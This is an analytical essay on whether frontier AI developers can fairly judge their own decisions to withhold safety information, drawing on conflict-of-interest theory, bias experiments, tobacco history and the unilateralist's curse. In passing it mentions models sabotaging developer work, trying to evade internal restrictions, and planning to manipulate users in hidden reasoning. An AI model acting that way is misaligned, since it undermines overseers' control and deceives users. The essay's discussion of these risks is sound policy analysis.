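# Conflict of interest when AI developers judge their own withholding decisions

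## What AI developers withhold, and why their judgement is conflicted

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are the best-known examples. These companies test their models for dangerous abilities, such as help with making a pathogen or breaking into a computer network, and publish some of what they find. They usually say they withhold the rest because full publication would help people who want to cause harm, and in some cases that is plainly true. But withholding also keeps useful knowledge from rival companies, and it can hide results that would embarrass the developer. A *withholding decision* is a developer's choice not to publish something it knows about the risks, testing or safeguards of its systems. When a developer makes one, it judges a question of public safety in which it has a financial interest.

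### What developers publish and what they leave out

Most of what outsiders know comes from system cards, risk reports and safety frameworks. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its test results, known faults and safeguards. In a risk report, the developer argues at length that the remaining dangers are acceptable. Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report, for example, covers the chance that its models might undermine the company's own work. A safety framework is a standing policy that lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions the company promises to take once a model has them.

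Developers tend to withhold the same kinds of information. For tests in biology and cyber security, they commonly publish a score and a short description, but not the questions or the prompts that drew the best performance out of the model. They say little about training methods, and they describe their monitoring in outline without giving the rules that trigger an alarm. The public mostly learns of incidents, such as a model trying to get around its restrictions inside the company, when the company chooses to disclose them. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but to the state rather than to the public.

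Models that a company uses internally to write code and help with research are especially hard for outsiders to observe. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) examined what developers could disclose about these models and what might make them reluctant to do so. Developers' possible reasons for reluctance are listed below by category.

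| What outsiders might ask about | Harm from attackers | Commercial interest | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities: test scores, share of computing given to internal use | none given | rivals learn research strategy, or hear of a new training run early | none given |
| Usage: tasks, autonomy, human review | none given | rivals learn proprietary workflows and new uses | high autonomy may draw public or regulatory scrutiny |
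| Safety mitigations: monitors, classifiers, stress tests | attackers learn about weak points | none given | poor results point to weak safety practice |
| Governance: prohibited uses, access, incidents | none given | none given | inadequate internal processes come to light |

Attackers appear in one of the table's four rows, and reputation in three. The table analyses possible disclosures rather than counting real ones, and it leaves out the biology tests, where the worry about attackers is strongest. Even so, it suggests that much of what developers might want to keep private has no obvious connection to attackers. The row on safety mitigations also needs dividing, because Charnock and colleagues point out that describing how a company shapes a model's behaviour in training will generally not expose a vulnerability, while describing a specific classifier or monitoring set-up could. They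 think that developers can manage most of the risks by publishing summaries and giving the detail to regulators and trusted outsiders. They concede that, for now, the companies will decide which information goes where.

Developers also withhold whole pieces of research. A 2025 forum post, *On closed-door AI safety research*, collects conflicting accounts from current and former staff. One OpenAI researcher says the company publishes most of its work on extreme risks, while a former colleague recalls pushback on several such projects. The post also cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that former researchers found it wary of publishing work that would help competitors or show its Gemini models in a bad light. The evidence is anecdotal, and the post attributes most unpublished safety work to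 researchers' lack of time to write papers.

### Information hazards and trade secrets

The safety reason for withholding information is usually called an information hazard, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Some hazards come from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Others come from a general idea, because a capable person can work out the details. Bostrom also describes the attention hazard, in which pointing to the most potent facts saves an adversary the work of searching, even when those facts are already public. Concealment can draw attention too, since an adversary who notices a blacked-out passage in a published document may infer that the hidden information is valuable.

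Bostrom's definition of an information hazard is wider than most people who borrow the phrase seem to realise, because it covers harm to anybody. His list of adversarial risks includes the *enemy hazard*, in which information makes a foe more dangerous, the *intellectual property hazard*, in which another firm obtains a company's knowledge and weakens its competitive position, and even an embarrassment hazard. He also notes that a hazard depends on point of view. A criminal faces an information hazard when someone might tell the police where he is, but the rest of us have no reason to protect him from it. Calling something an information hazard is therefore not enough reason for the public to accept its secrecy. That depends on who would be harmed and whether they ought to be spared. Bostrom catalogued the harms and deliberately did not weigh them against the benefits of openness.

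A trade secret is information that has commercial value because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. If someone steals it, the owner can sue. Once the owner publishes it, the protection ends, so a company has a reason to withhold information even when releasing it could hurt nobody.

The same passage can contain both hazardous information and trade secrets. Suppose a draft system card has a paragraph on how the developer filtered dangerous biology out of its training data. It gives the topics the filter looks for, the software that scores each document, the cut-off score, the share of the data removed and the effect on the model's ordinary abilities. The topics show an attacker what specialists consider most dangerous, and the cut-off is a clue to what got through the filter and what someone would have to teach the model afterwards. The same details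 show a rival company how to build a filter that works and does little damage to the product, which is expensive to find by trial and error. The developer cannot separate the hazardous information from the trade secrets. If it deletes the paragraph, it can honestly cite safety, but outsiders cannot tell whether it would have deleted the paragraph for commercial reasons alone.

Sometimes the two reasons merge. Charnock and colleagues mention the worry that if one company visibly shifted its computing power towards internal research, others might feel compelled to speed up. By that argument, keeping information from competitors is itself a safety measure. The argument may be right, but it would justify withholding almost anything a competitor would like to know.

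### OpenAI's reasons in its own words

OpenAI has twice given mixed reasons in public. In March 2023 it released a long technical report on its model GPT-4, which included a good deal about testing and known risks but nothing about the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the amount of computing, the construction of the dataset or the training method. The company cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" without saying which reason applied to which item. It also said that it planned to share further details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh these considerations against the scientific value of openness. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that week that safety was not yet as salient a reason as competition.

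The other case dates from September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI showed users a summary and hid the raw text. In its announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, it said it had weighed several factors, including user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning. The monitoring argument has some substance. A company that reads the raw text might catch a model planning to manipulate a user, but only if the company has not trained the text to look acceptable, and text without that training may contain things the company would rather not display. The announcement did not explain the competitive advantage, but presumably OpenAI meant that rivals could train their own models on the text.

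Disclosure has changed unevenly since then. The Chinese company DeepSeek displayed the full reasoning of its R1 model in January 2025, and OpenAI began to show more detailed summaries soon afterwards. Anthropic showed its model's raw reasoning that February but had largely switched to summaries by May. Developers now publish far more about testing and safeguards than they did in 2023. Anthropic released detailed test results for its Mythos model before the model was generally available, and disclosed that it had set aside 24 hours for stress tests before wide internal use. Outside reviewers such as METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, have started to examine some redactions (passages removed from published documents), and state laws now specify the grounds on which developers may make them. Developers still disclose about as little about model size and training as OpenAI did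 for GPT-4.

### Thompson's account of conflict of interest

Both cases show that OpenAI had a conflict of interest, in a sense that comes from medicine, though they don't show that it decided wrongly or that anyone there acted in bad faith. Dennis Thompson, a political philosopher at Harvard, set out this sense in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), which is about doctors and researchers with financial ties to industry, and restated it in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (2009). The primary interest is the purpose of the professional's work, such as the welfare of patients. The secondary interest is something else the professional stands to gain, typically money, and wanting it is usually legitimate. A conflict of interest is a set of circumstances that people reasonably believe creates a substantial risk that the secondary interest will unduly influence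 judgement about the primary one. A doctor who buys shares in a drug company has a conflict of interest from that day, even if she never writes a bad prescription. If the shares sway her judgement, Thompson says, she has committed a different and worse offence.

Thompson thinks that conflict of interest rules exist so that nobody has to investigate motives. Investigating them would be intrusive and would usually fail, since several considerations affect each decision and decision makers do not always know what moved them. He therefore thinks that people accused of a conflict miss the point when they reply, as they often do, that they would never let money influence them. A more careful reply is "judge my decision, and ignore my interests". Thompson answers that the people affected often cannot judge the decision, and that those who can may do so only after the damage is done. This answer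 is stronger for AI developers than for doctors, because a patient can ask another doctor about her prescription, but a reader who doubts a redaction cannot see what was removed.

On Thompson's scheme, a conflict of interest is more severe when the gain is larger, the relationship is longer and closer, and the decision maker has more discretion. It is also worse when much is at stake for many people and nobody holds the decision maker to account. Developers do badly on nearly all of these criteria. However, Thompson allows that it may be necessary to accept a conflict because the person who has it knows things that nobody else knows, such as a scientist who discovered and patented a treatment and whose help is needed to design a valid trial. A developer's knowledge of its own model is somewhat similar. But Thompson adds that without sustained and independent oversight, "managing" a conflict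 amounts to permitting it.

The US Institute of Medicine built on Thompson's work for its definition in the National Academies' *Conflict of Interest*. In *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, the legal scholar Marc Rodwin objects that such definitions depart from legal usage and invite confusion. He argues that in law, a conflict exists only where someone has an obligation to serve a party or perform a role, and also has incentives or loyalties that encourage them to breach it. If a developer owes the public nothing beyond what any seller owes, then it has no conflict when it guards its secrets and is simply pursuing its interests. The best answer is probably that developers have taken on a role. They publicly say they will assess the dangers of their models and act on the results, and where a statute allows them to redact a safety document for specified reasons, they are applying a public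 standard to their own papers. Outside those settings, Rodwin's objection is strong.

### Judging one's own cause

Lawyers have worried about conflicts of interest for much longer than doctors. The maxim *nemo judex in causa sua*, no one is judge in their own cause, goes back to Roman law, and an imperial decree of 376 forbade people to decide their own cases. In England, Edward Coke held in Bonham's Case (1610) that the College of Physicians could not judge a dispute to which it was a party. In *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords disqualified the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, because he held shares in the canal company and had ruled in its favour. Nobody suggested that the shares had influenced him. According to the New Law Journal, Lord Campbell said in that case that the maxim should be "held sacred" and should apply to any cause in which the judge has an interest,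 even if he is not a party.

Judges must also avoid the appearance of bias. In 1923 an English court overturned a motorcyclist's conviction for dangerous driving because the magistrates' clerk belonged to a law firm acting against him in a claim over the same accident. The case is the source of the saying that justice must not only be done but be seen to be done. The House of Lords later applied this principle to one of its own rulings. In November 1998 it ruled by three to two that Augusto Pinochet, the former Chilean dictator, had no immunity from arrest. It then emerged that Lord Hoffmann, one of the three judges in the majority, was an unpaid director of a charity tied to Amnesty International, which had joined the case against Pinochet. The Lords cancelled the ruling, even though Pinochet's side, as Lord Browne-Wilkinson stressed in *In re Pinochet* (1999), did not allege actual bias.

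The maxim developed around courts and public bodies, so it does not automatically apply to a company that declines to publish a document. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule goes further, calling it a misleading half-truth even within constitutional law, where designers of institutions often trade impartiality for other things, such as expertise. The cases still show that one can object to who made a decision without claiming that the decision was wrong.

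### Being right and having the standing to decide

Whether a withholding decision was correct is a separate question from whether the developer had the standing to make it. A decision is correct if an impartial and well-informed judge would also have kept the passage secret. If such a judge would not have, the developer has engaged in *over-withholding*. A company can be right about everything it withholds and still be the wrong body to have the final say, and a properly appointed panel can still make technical mistakes. Someone has to read the hidden passage to check whether withholding it was correct, but standing can be judged without access to it, by looking at who decided, what they stood to gain and who could have overruled them.

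When asked what gives them standing to decide what to withhold, developers tend to answer that they built the model and understand the threat. The philosopher David Estlund named this step from knowledge to authority in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006). Arguing against giving economists more votes because they know more about policy, he replied, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he argues more generally that even if some people know better what should be done, their authority over the rest does not follow without some further principle linking the two.

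The comparison with Estlund's argument holds to the extent that a developer who withholds information decides for other people how much they may know about a risk they will bear whether they like it or not. But Estlund was concerned with coercion, and a developer could fairly reply that it isn't trying to be anybody's boss, since keeping a file to itself forces nobody to do anything.

In *Political Authority and Expertise*, Peter argues that expertise can ground legitimate authority, but that mutual accountability matters because political decisions often concern complex issues on which sufficiently robust expertise is not available. How far this supports developers' authority to withhold a passage depends on what the passage contains. Specialists can know whether a protocol would help someone grow a dangerous virus. Judgements about whether publishing a description of a company's monitoring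 would help defenders more than attackers are much less reliable, and the developer's engineers have no special training in making them.

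## The case against developers judging alone

The case against letting developers decide alone what to withhold has four premises:

1. A developer gains from keeping some information about its models secret, even when publication would harm nobody.
2. Outsiders cannot test the developer's reason for withholding a passage without seeing the passage.
3. Nobody therefore corrects the developer's mistakes, and because of the gain in premise 1 they lean towards secrecy.
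4. The people who bear the risk have no good reason to accept the developer's verdict, since they can neither check it nor overrule it.

Premises 1 to 3 are about whether developers judge correctly. Together they predict that developers will withhold too much, which evidence could disprove. Premise 4 is about whether developers have the standing to judge alone, so it would hold even if a developer had never made a mistake.

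Fear of lawsuits, like fear of rivals, can lead developers to stay silent. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of what companies' annual reports disclose about AI, describes a widening gap between the volume of disclosure and its quality. One possible explanation it gives is that companies rationally choose to be vague because a specific statement about a risk may create liability or alarm investors. It also gives two innocent explanations: annual reports may favour hedged language, and methods for managing AI risk may be immature. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports a similar worry, based on the informed opinion of workshop participants rather than on measurement. Without legal protection for disclosing a danger before they have a fix, the participants thought, developers, evaluators and governments may have strong reasons to suppress it.

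On premise 2, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of the world's largest companies across many sectors, suggests that even careful companies have little incentive to speak up. Most of the companies acknowledged no AI risks in public, and those that did gained little credit and may even have invited criticism. Silence is therefore not a reliable sign of carelessness, and an outsider cannot distinguish a company that manages its risks quietly from one that does not manage them at all. A frontier developer's silence is even harder to interpret, because the developer sometimes has a legitimate reason for it.

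Premise 2 has exceptions. Outsiders can experiment on a released model, employees can leak, and courts and agencies that examined secrecy claims have sometimes found little that needed to be secret. But these checks tend to come late, and they miss most decisions.

The obvious objection to premise 4 is that people routinely accept verdicts they cannot check, such as those of pilots and pharmacists. But regulators license pilots and can ground them, whereas developers largely write the policies by which they judge themselves and can change those policies. *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (WBUR, 2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier commitments.

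### An illustrative model

Even if developers are biased, someone else might not decide better. A simple model with invented numbers shows when someone else would. Let H be the public harm from disclosing an item, B the public benefit, and c the developer's private gain from secrecy, all in the same units. An impartial judge who knows H withholds the item when H is at least B. The developer withholds it when H + c is at least B.

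Suppose B is 10 for every item, c is 4, and H is spread evenly from 0 to 20. The impartial judge withholds every item with H of 10 or more, which is 50% of items. The developer withholds every item with H of 6 or more, which is 70%. The items between 6 and 10 make up 20% of the total, so 2 in every 7 items the developer withholds should have been published. The other 5 are rightly withheld, so a few well-chosen examples of justified withholding are weak evidence about the rest.

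Suppose a reviewer has no stake in the decision but knows less than the developer. The reviewer's estimate of H is off by up to n in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. The reviewer judges items more than n away from 10 correctly, because no error is large enough to move the estimate across 10. Items within n of 10 make up n/10 of the total. The reviewer gets the borderline ones wrong half the time and the ones at the edge of the range almost never, for an average of a quarter. So the reviewer errs on n/10 × 1/4 = n/40 of all items, while the developer errs on c/20. The reviewer does better only if n is below 2c, which here is 8.

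Counting errors gives small and large mistakes equal weight. Mistakes can instead be weighted by size, measured as the gap between H and B. The developer's mistakes have an average size of c/2 and the reviewer's n/3, so the losses per item are c²/40 and n²/120. By this measure, the reviewer does better than the developer only if n is below √3 × c, or about 6.9.

| Who decides | Share of items decided wrongly | Average loss per item |
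|---|---|---|
| Developer, c = 4 | 20% | 0.40 |
| Reviewer, n = 4 | 10% | 0.13 |
| Reviewer, n = 6 | 15% | 0.30 |
| Reviewer, n = 8 | 20% | 0.53 |
| Reviewer, n = 10 | 25% | 0.83 |

The table makes the reviewer look better than it should in one respect. All the developer's mistakes keep harmless things secret, whereas half the reviewer's mistakes publish something dangerous, which can't be undone. If a wrongful publication counts three times as much as a wrongful secret, then on a simple count of errors the reviewer must keep n below 4.

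The table also makes the developer look too accurate, because it is based on the developer knowing H exactly. If the developer's estimate can be off by up to 6 in either direction too, the developer decides about 22% of items wrongly, compared with 15% for an equally uncertain reviewer. With equal knowledge, the impartial party always does better. In practice, the comparison depends on how much of the developer's knowledge a reviewer can acquire, and that is mostly a matter of access.

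The assumption that H, the harm from publishing an item, is evenly spread also matters. If nearly every item were either plainly dangerous, like a protocol for growing a virus, or plainly harmless, like a description of who sits on a safety committee, both parties would nearly always decide correctly, and the only question left would be who has standing to decide. The developer's private gain from withholding leads to wrong decisions in the middle of the range, for example about descriptions of monitoring or data filters.

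### Experiments on self-serving judgement

The model assumes that a private gain shifts the developer's decision. The shift could be deliberate, but it could also happen to people who sincerely try to be fair. The best evidence for the second possibility comes from experiments on bargaining over a lawsuit.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave pairs of business students 27 pages of material on a collision between a motorcycle and a car. One student played the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the defendant. Both knew that they had the same material and that a judge had read it and decided on an award. Before bargaining, each student privately guessed the award and earned a reward if the guess was close. They then had 30 minutes to settle, and each was charged $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they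 failed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

In earlier experiments of this kind, the plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as high as the defendants'. This time, the two sides' guesses differed by an average of $6,562 in the 39 pairs who settled and $41,800 in the 10 pairs who didn't. The students probably weren't posturing, since they had an incentive to guess accurately and the other side didn't see their guesses.

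The bias depends partly on when people learn which side they are on. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describes an earlier version of the experiment in which some students learned their role before they read the case papers and others only after they had read them and made their guesses. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, report that deadlock was more frequent in the original experiment when students knew their role first, and their own laboratory replication produced largely the same result. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, trace the bias to selective evaluation of information, in which people give more weight to the facts that favour them as they read. Employees who review a draft system card are in the position of the students who learned their role first, because they know which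 company they work for before they start reading.

Warning people about the bias did not help. Babcock and colleagues report that students who learned of it expected it in their opponents but seemed to think themselves immune. Asking students to list the weaknesses of their own case did help. In the control group 35% of pairs failed to settle, against 4% of the pairs who wrote such lists, and the average gap between the two sides' guesses fell from $21,783 to $4,676. A developer could easily copy this by having whoever proposes a redaction write out the best argument for publishing the passage. The exercise would probably do more against honest bias than against a manager who knows what the company gains from the deletion.

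The subjects were 49 pairs of students with course grades at stake, and their opponents' guesses exposed the bias. A developer's safety team has no opponent with the same papers, so its bias could persist unnoticed. Babcock and colleagues doubt that professionals would be less biased than students, citing research which suggests that experienced trial lawyers and negotiators of teachers' contracts are susceptible too.

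Bias can appear even in people who don't stand to win a lawsuit. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that affiliation with an interested party easily influenced people's judgements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Participants' private judgements matched their public ones, which suggests they believed what they said.

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) had already applied this line of thought to the accounting scandals of the preceding years. Its theory of "moral seduction" holds that conflicts of interest compromise professionals, who often don't realize how far they have been compromised. The theory is an interpretation of the scandals and doesn't measure how often auditors go wrong, though a field experiment with paid auditors in Gujarat is consistent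 with it. If the theory is right, it supports Thompson's view that decision makers do not always know what moved them, and a developer's sincere assurance is weak evidence that its decision to withhold was unbiased.

### Lessons from tobacco, drugs and chemicals

A passage that someone deletes from a report is only one way for a company to keep a risk out of sight. Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, draw on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to sort the methods into four types:

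- **Information generation:** influencing which research happens and how.
- **Information visibility:** controlling what the company shares, inside and outside.
- **Perceived credibility:** shaping how others interpret the evidence and whether they trust it.
- **Acknowledgement:** avoiding or limiting recognition of a risk.

Withholding decisions belong to the second type. The classification shows that a rule about redactions would miss worrying tests that a company never runs, since these leave no result to withhold and no redaction for readers to notice. Ezell and Bucknall therefore list remedies that go beyond confidentiality, including mandatory experiments, outside risk assessments and whistleblower protection.

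The tobacco industry used all four methods. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, recounts how cigarette makers' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. One executive wrote that "doubt is our product". The companies supported research bodies that would call for more studies, and they lobbied for a mild warning on the packet. Litigation eventually made the documents public, and a 1998 settlement committed the companies to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

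Oil companies behaved in much the same way. Bommasani and colleagues report that ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company's public statements called such projections speculative. E&E News' *Paper tells how industries ‘shape the narrative’ on health threats* describes researchers who used internal company documents to argue that chemical and fossil fuel firms followed the tobacco industry's example.

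This history's relevance to AI developers is open to dispute. Bommasani and colleagues say they are not suggesting that AI companies have the same motives as oil and tobacco companies, and they note that many developers have called for transparency and published safety frameworks. The precedents are also a biased sample, since scholars study tobacco because the concealment came to light. They show that companies can hide what they know for decades, but not how many companies do.

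The comparison with tobacco is unfair to developers in one respect. Nobody could have used the cigarette makers' cancer research as a weapon, so their secrecy had no public benefit. Some AI secrecy does benefit the public, and Brundage and colleagues, who are sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", accept that many safety-relevant details are legitimately confidential. However, outsiders could study smokers without the industry's permission, and by 1954 an American Cancer Society study had found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. Nobody outside a developer can run a comparable study on a model that the company uses only internally, so premise 2 is stronger for AI than it was for tobacco.

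Outside research is not wholly independent of the companies either. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a 2020 study of a handful of prestigious universities in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point been funded or employed by large technology companies. These ties make the faculty a weaker check on what developers say, though they don't show that the faculty's findings are wrong.

### Claims of danger as marketing

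AI executives regularly warn that their product might be deadly, something cigarette makers never boasted about. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* contrasts these executives with the nuclear industry, which always played down its risks. It suggests that talk of extinction served to draw politicians' attention away from documented harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. Hiscott reports a related "cynical interpretation" that industry leaders overstate the dangers so that regulators will treat them as the only people able to solve the problem. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) argues that companies can also use safety work, including evaluations and alignment techniques, as a tool of legal influence.

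When a company says a product is too dangerous to release, it also implies that the product is powerful. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible paragraphs, but published only a small version because, it said, people might use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. Some researchers accused it of seeking publicity and of making its results hard to check. OpenAI replied that the decision was an experiment in how to publish such work, and that it was not sure the decision was right. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two computer scientists outside the company had released a copy of similar size.

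The GPT-2 episode is often described as a false alarm, and in hindsight the harm was probably low. But OpenAI did not know that in February 2019, and a judge with no stake might also have withheld the full model for a few months. The outcome doesn't show whether OpenAI made the announcement to generate hype, as critics charged.

The dispute returned in April 2026, when Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations, saying it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Sceptics again saw the decision as advertising. Anthropic answered that defenders needed time to find and repair the flaws before models of similar ability became widely available. This is a better reason than OpenAI had for withholding GPT-2 in 2019, because defenders can fix software flaws during the delay, whereas it was never clear what readers could do in nine months to prepare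 for machine-written spam. Holding back a commercial model also costs its maker sales, while GPT-2 was a research release with no paying customers. But a limited launch could also suit a company short of computing capacity, and outsiders without access to the model had to take much of Anthropic's claim on trust.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has used the tobacco comparison to argue for candour, warning that AI companies that aren't open about risks could repeat the mistakes of cigarette and opioid makers (Madhyamam, *Anthropic CEO warns AI industry against repeating tobacco and opioid playbook*). If critics treat playing down risk as behaving like a tobacco firm and dismiss stressing risk as hype, no statement about risk could count in any company's favour. It is more useful to check the particular claim, for instance by letting outsiders test whether the model can do what the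 developer says, than to guess at the motive.

The possibility of exaggeration also complicates premise 3. In the model above, suppose the developer gains 3 from a reputation for dangerous technology whenever it withholds something. Its gain from secrecy rises from 4 to 7, so it withholds 85% of items, and about 41% of those should have been published. Suppose instead that the developer has a frightening test result that would impress customers and investors, so that it gains 6 from publishing. This outweighs the gain of 4 from secrecy, and the developer will publish items with H between 10 and 12 that an impartial judge would have kept secret. A developer tends to err in its own favour, which often means too much secrecy but can mean publishing something hazardous.

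## The case for leaving the decision with developers

Defenders of developer discretion can concede that developers are biased and still argue that a biased judge who understands the material does less damage than an impartial one who doesn't. They can also argue that showing the material to an outsider carries a risk. The staff who ran a biology test know which prompt produced the dangerous answer and how much of the method a stranger would need to reproduce it. They can act within hours, and their company is accountable for the result. The company also owns the information.

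### Speed, leaks, liability and ownership

The need for speed is a good reason to let the developer decide first. Suppose a company learns that somebody has found a way around one of its safeguards. Staff have to decide at once whether to warn other developers, tell customers or stay silent until they have a fix, and a panel that meets once a month can't help them. But the panel could still review their decision afterwards, so speed doesn't justify giving the developer the last word.

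A stronger consideration is that a company can release next year what it withholds today, but can't recall what it has published. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give the example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each kept the secret. Then staff at the *Progressive* magazine pieced the mechanism together and published it, arguing that nuclear secrecy did more harm than good, and no government could make it secret again. Anyone unsure how dangerous a passage is should therefore lean towards withholding it for now. Delay can also do harm, though, since a warning about a faulty safeguard is of little use to people who have already relied on it.

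Each added reader could also leak the passage. How much this matters depends on how many people have already read it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each reader has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. If 5 employees have read it, the yearly chance of a leak is about 0.5%, and adding 5 outside reviewers doubles that. If 200 employees have read it, the chance is already about 18%, and the same 5 reviewers add less than half a percentage point. A developer could reply that it can vet and sue its own staff more easily than outsiders, though having reviewers read on the company's premises would reduce that difference. The added risk is a serious concern for a small class of tightly held secrets, such as the details of a biology test, but a minor one for a document that half the company has seen.

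Liability and reputation mostly push developers toward withholding. A company whose published method helped somebody build a weapon would face lawsuits and public anger, while a company that kept a harmless passage secret would normally face no consequences, because nobody would find out. These pressures give developers good reason not to publish too much, but their critics expect them to err by withholding too much.

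Ownership alone does not settle whether a developer may withhold information. A trade secret gives its owner a claim against thieves and rivals, but states sometimes require owners to disclose secrets that bear on safety. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) cites Pennsylvania's rules on oil storage tanks, which let the state require disclosure of information about public health or the environment even if it is a trade secret.

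### The unilateralist's curse

Irreversibility matters more when several parties hold the same information, because any one of them can release it. Bostrom and colleagues imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV while working on a vaccine. Most think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. Although nobody acted selfishly, the most optimistic member made the decision for the whole group.

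Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. In their model, N people each estimate an action's true value to the public, V, with a random error, and each acts if their estimate is positive. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x. If the action is harmful (V < 0), one person correctly holds back with probability F(−V), and the chance that at least one of the N people goes ahead is 1 − F(−V)^N. If V = −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, one person alone acts wrongly about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50% with four people and about 58% with five.

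Each person should therefore require more than a slightly positive estimate before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best cut-off when V is normally distributed around zero with the same spread as the errors. It is 0 for one person, 0.54 for two and 1 for four. Frontier developers probably know many of the same things, such as general methods for getting past a type of safeguard, so they have reason to be slower to publish than their estimates suggest.

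That is a reason to withhold, but it doesn't favour letting each developer decide alone. Bostrom and colleagues mostly propose remedies that give the decision to a group. People in this position can share their reasoning, defer to existing institutions or hold a majority vote. In the model, majority voting does almost as well as a judge who knows the action's value exactly. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety together, and the pause held until the Asilomar conference produced guidelines in February 1975. Bostrom and colleagues also mention a moral argument for giving a vote to everyone the decision will affect, though they leave the question open. Developers can't discuss a hazardous detail without revealing it to one another, which favours a small group over a large one.

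The curse also does not arise when only one company has the information, which is true of much of what developers withhold, including their own incidents, test results and monitoring arrangements. The model leaves out self-interest too. Bostrom and colleagues intend their advice for people acting out of concern for the common good, and they accept that it would do harm in a group already too reluctant to act alone. A developer that gains from secrecy already leans towards withholding, so if it also raises its bar for disclosure to allow for the curse, it may withhold far too much.

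The curse can work in reverse when any one person can block a good action. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling and give vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example. Suppose a company's safety, security, legal, communications and commercial teams can each strike a passage from a draft system card, and that publishing the passage would actually be worth +1. If each team judges sincerely, with the same random error as before, the chance that at least one strikes it is again about 58%. A company could easily withhold too much this way without anyone intending it.

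Bostrom and colleagues also discuss an objection from whistleblowing. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history gives no clear support to universal conformity, a point that the forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* stresses. They answer that people may remember lone actors' successes better than their failures, and that the curse could be real even if other pressures towards obedience were stronger in the past. The example matters for AI because the people with access to a company's secrets are mostly its employees, and a vote among them would leave out everyone else who bears the risk.

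### Vermeule on the limits of impartiality

The best general defence of letting people judge their own cause comes from constitutional law. Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, points out that American public law often allows this. Legislators set their own salaries and often draw their own districts. Each Supreme Court Justice decides whether to step aside from a case, and nobody can review the decision. Vermeule argues that anyone who objects to such an arrangement must also ask whether the conflict is avoidable and, if it is, whether avoiding it would be better overall.

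Judging one's own case is sometimes unavoidable. In *Martin v. Hunter's Lessee* (1816), Justice Joseph Story addressed the worry that federal courts would favour their own power if they could overturn state courts on questions of federal law. He replied that final authority must rest somewhere, and that if federal courts didn't have it, state courts would be the final judges of their own jurisdiction. Developers can similarly argue that outside reviewers have interests too. An auditor may want next year's contract, and a government office may want to avoid public alarm. But reviewers' biases may be weaker than the developer's, and Vermeule advises comparing the biases of all the candidates in such cases.

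Where an impartial judge is available, Vermeule thinks impartiality can still cost too much. He considers money, expertise, independence and what he calls institutional energy:

- **Money.** In the early rounds of a local tennis tournament, players call their own lines because referees for every match would be too expensive. A developer may make dozens of small deletions in each system card, and a referee for every one would be similarly hard to justify. But Vermeule warns that the tennis arrangement is fragile, since players call fairly partly because their opponents can retaliate, and selfish calls multiply as the match nears its end. A developer has no opponent who can retaliate in this way.
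- **Expertise.** People with a stake in a decision have the strongest incentive to learn about it. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the US Supreme Court let a state medical board investigate doctors, bring charges against them and then judge the charges. Coke had condemned much the same arrangement in Bonham's Case, but the Court thought that a ban would disable too many procedures that worked well.
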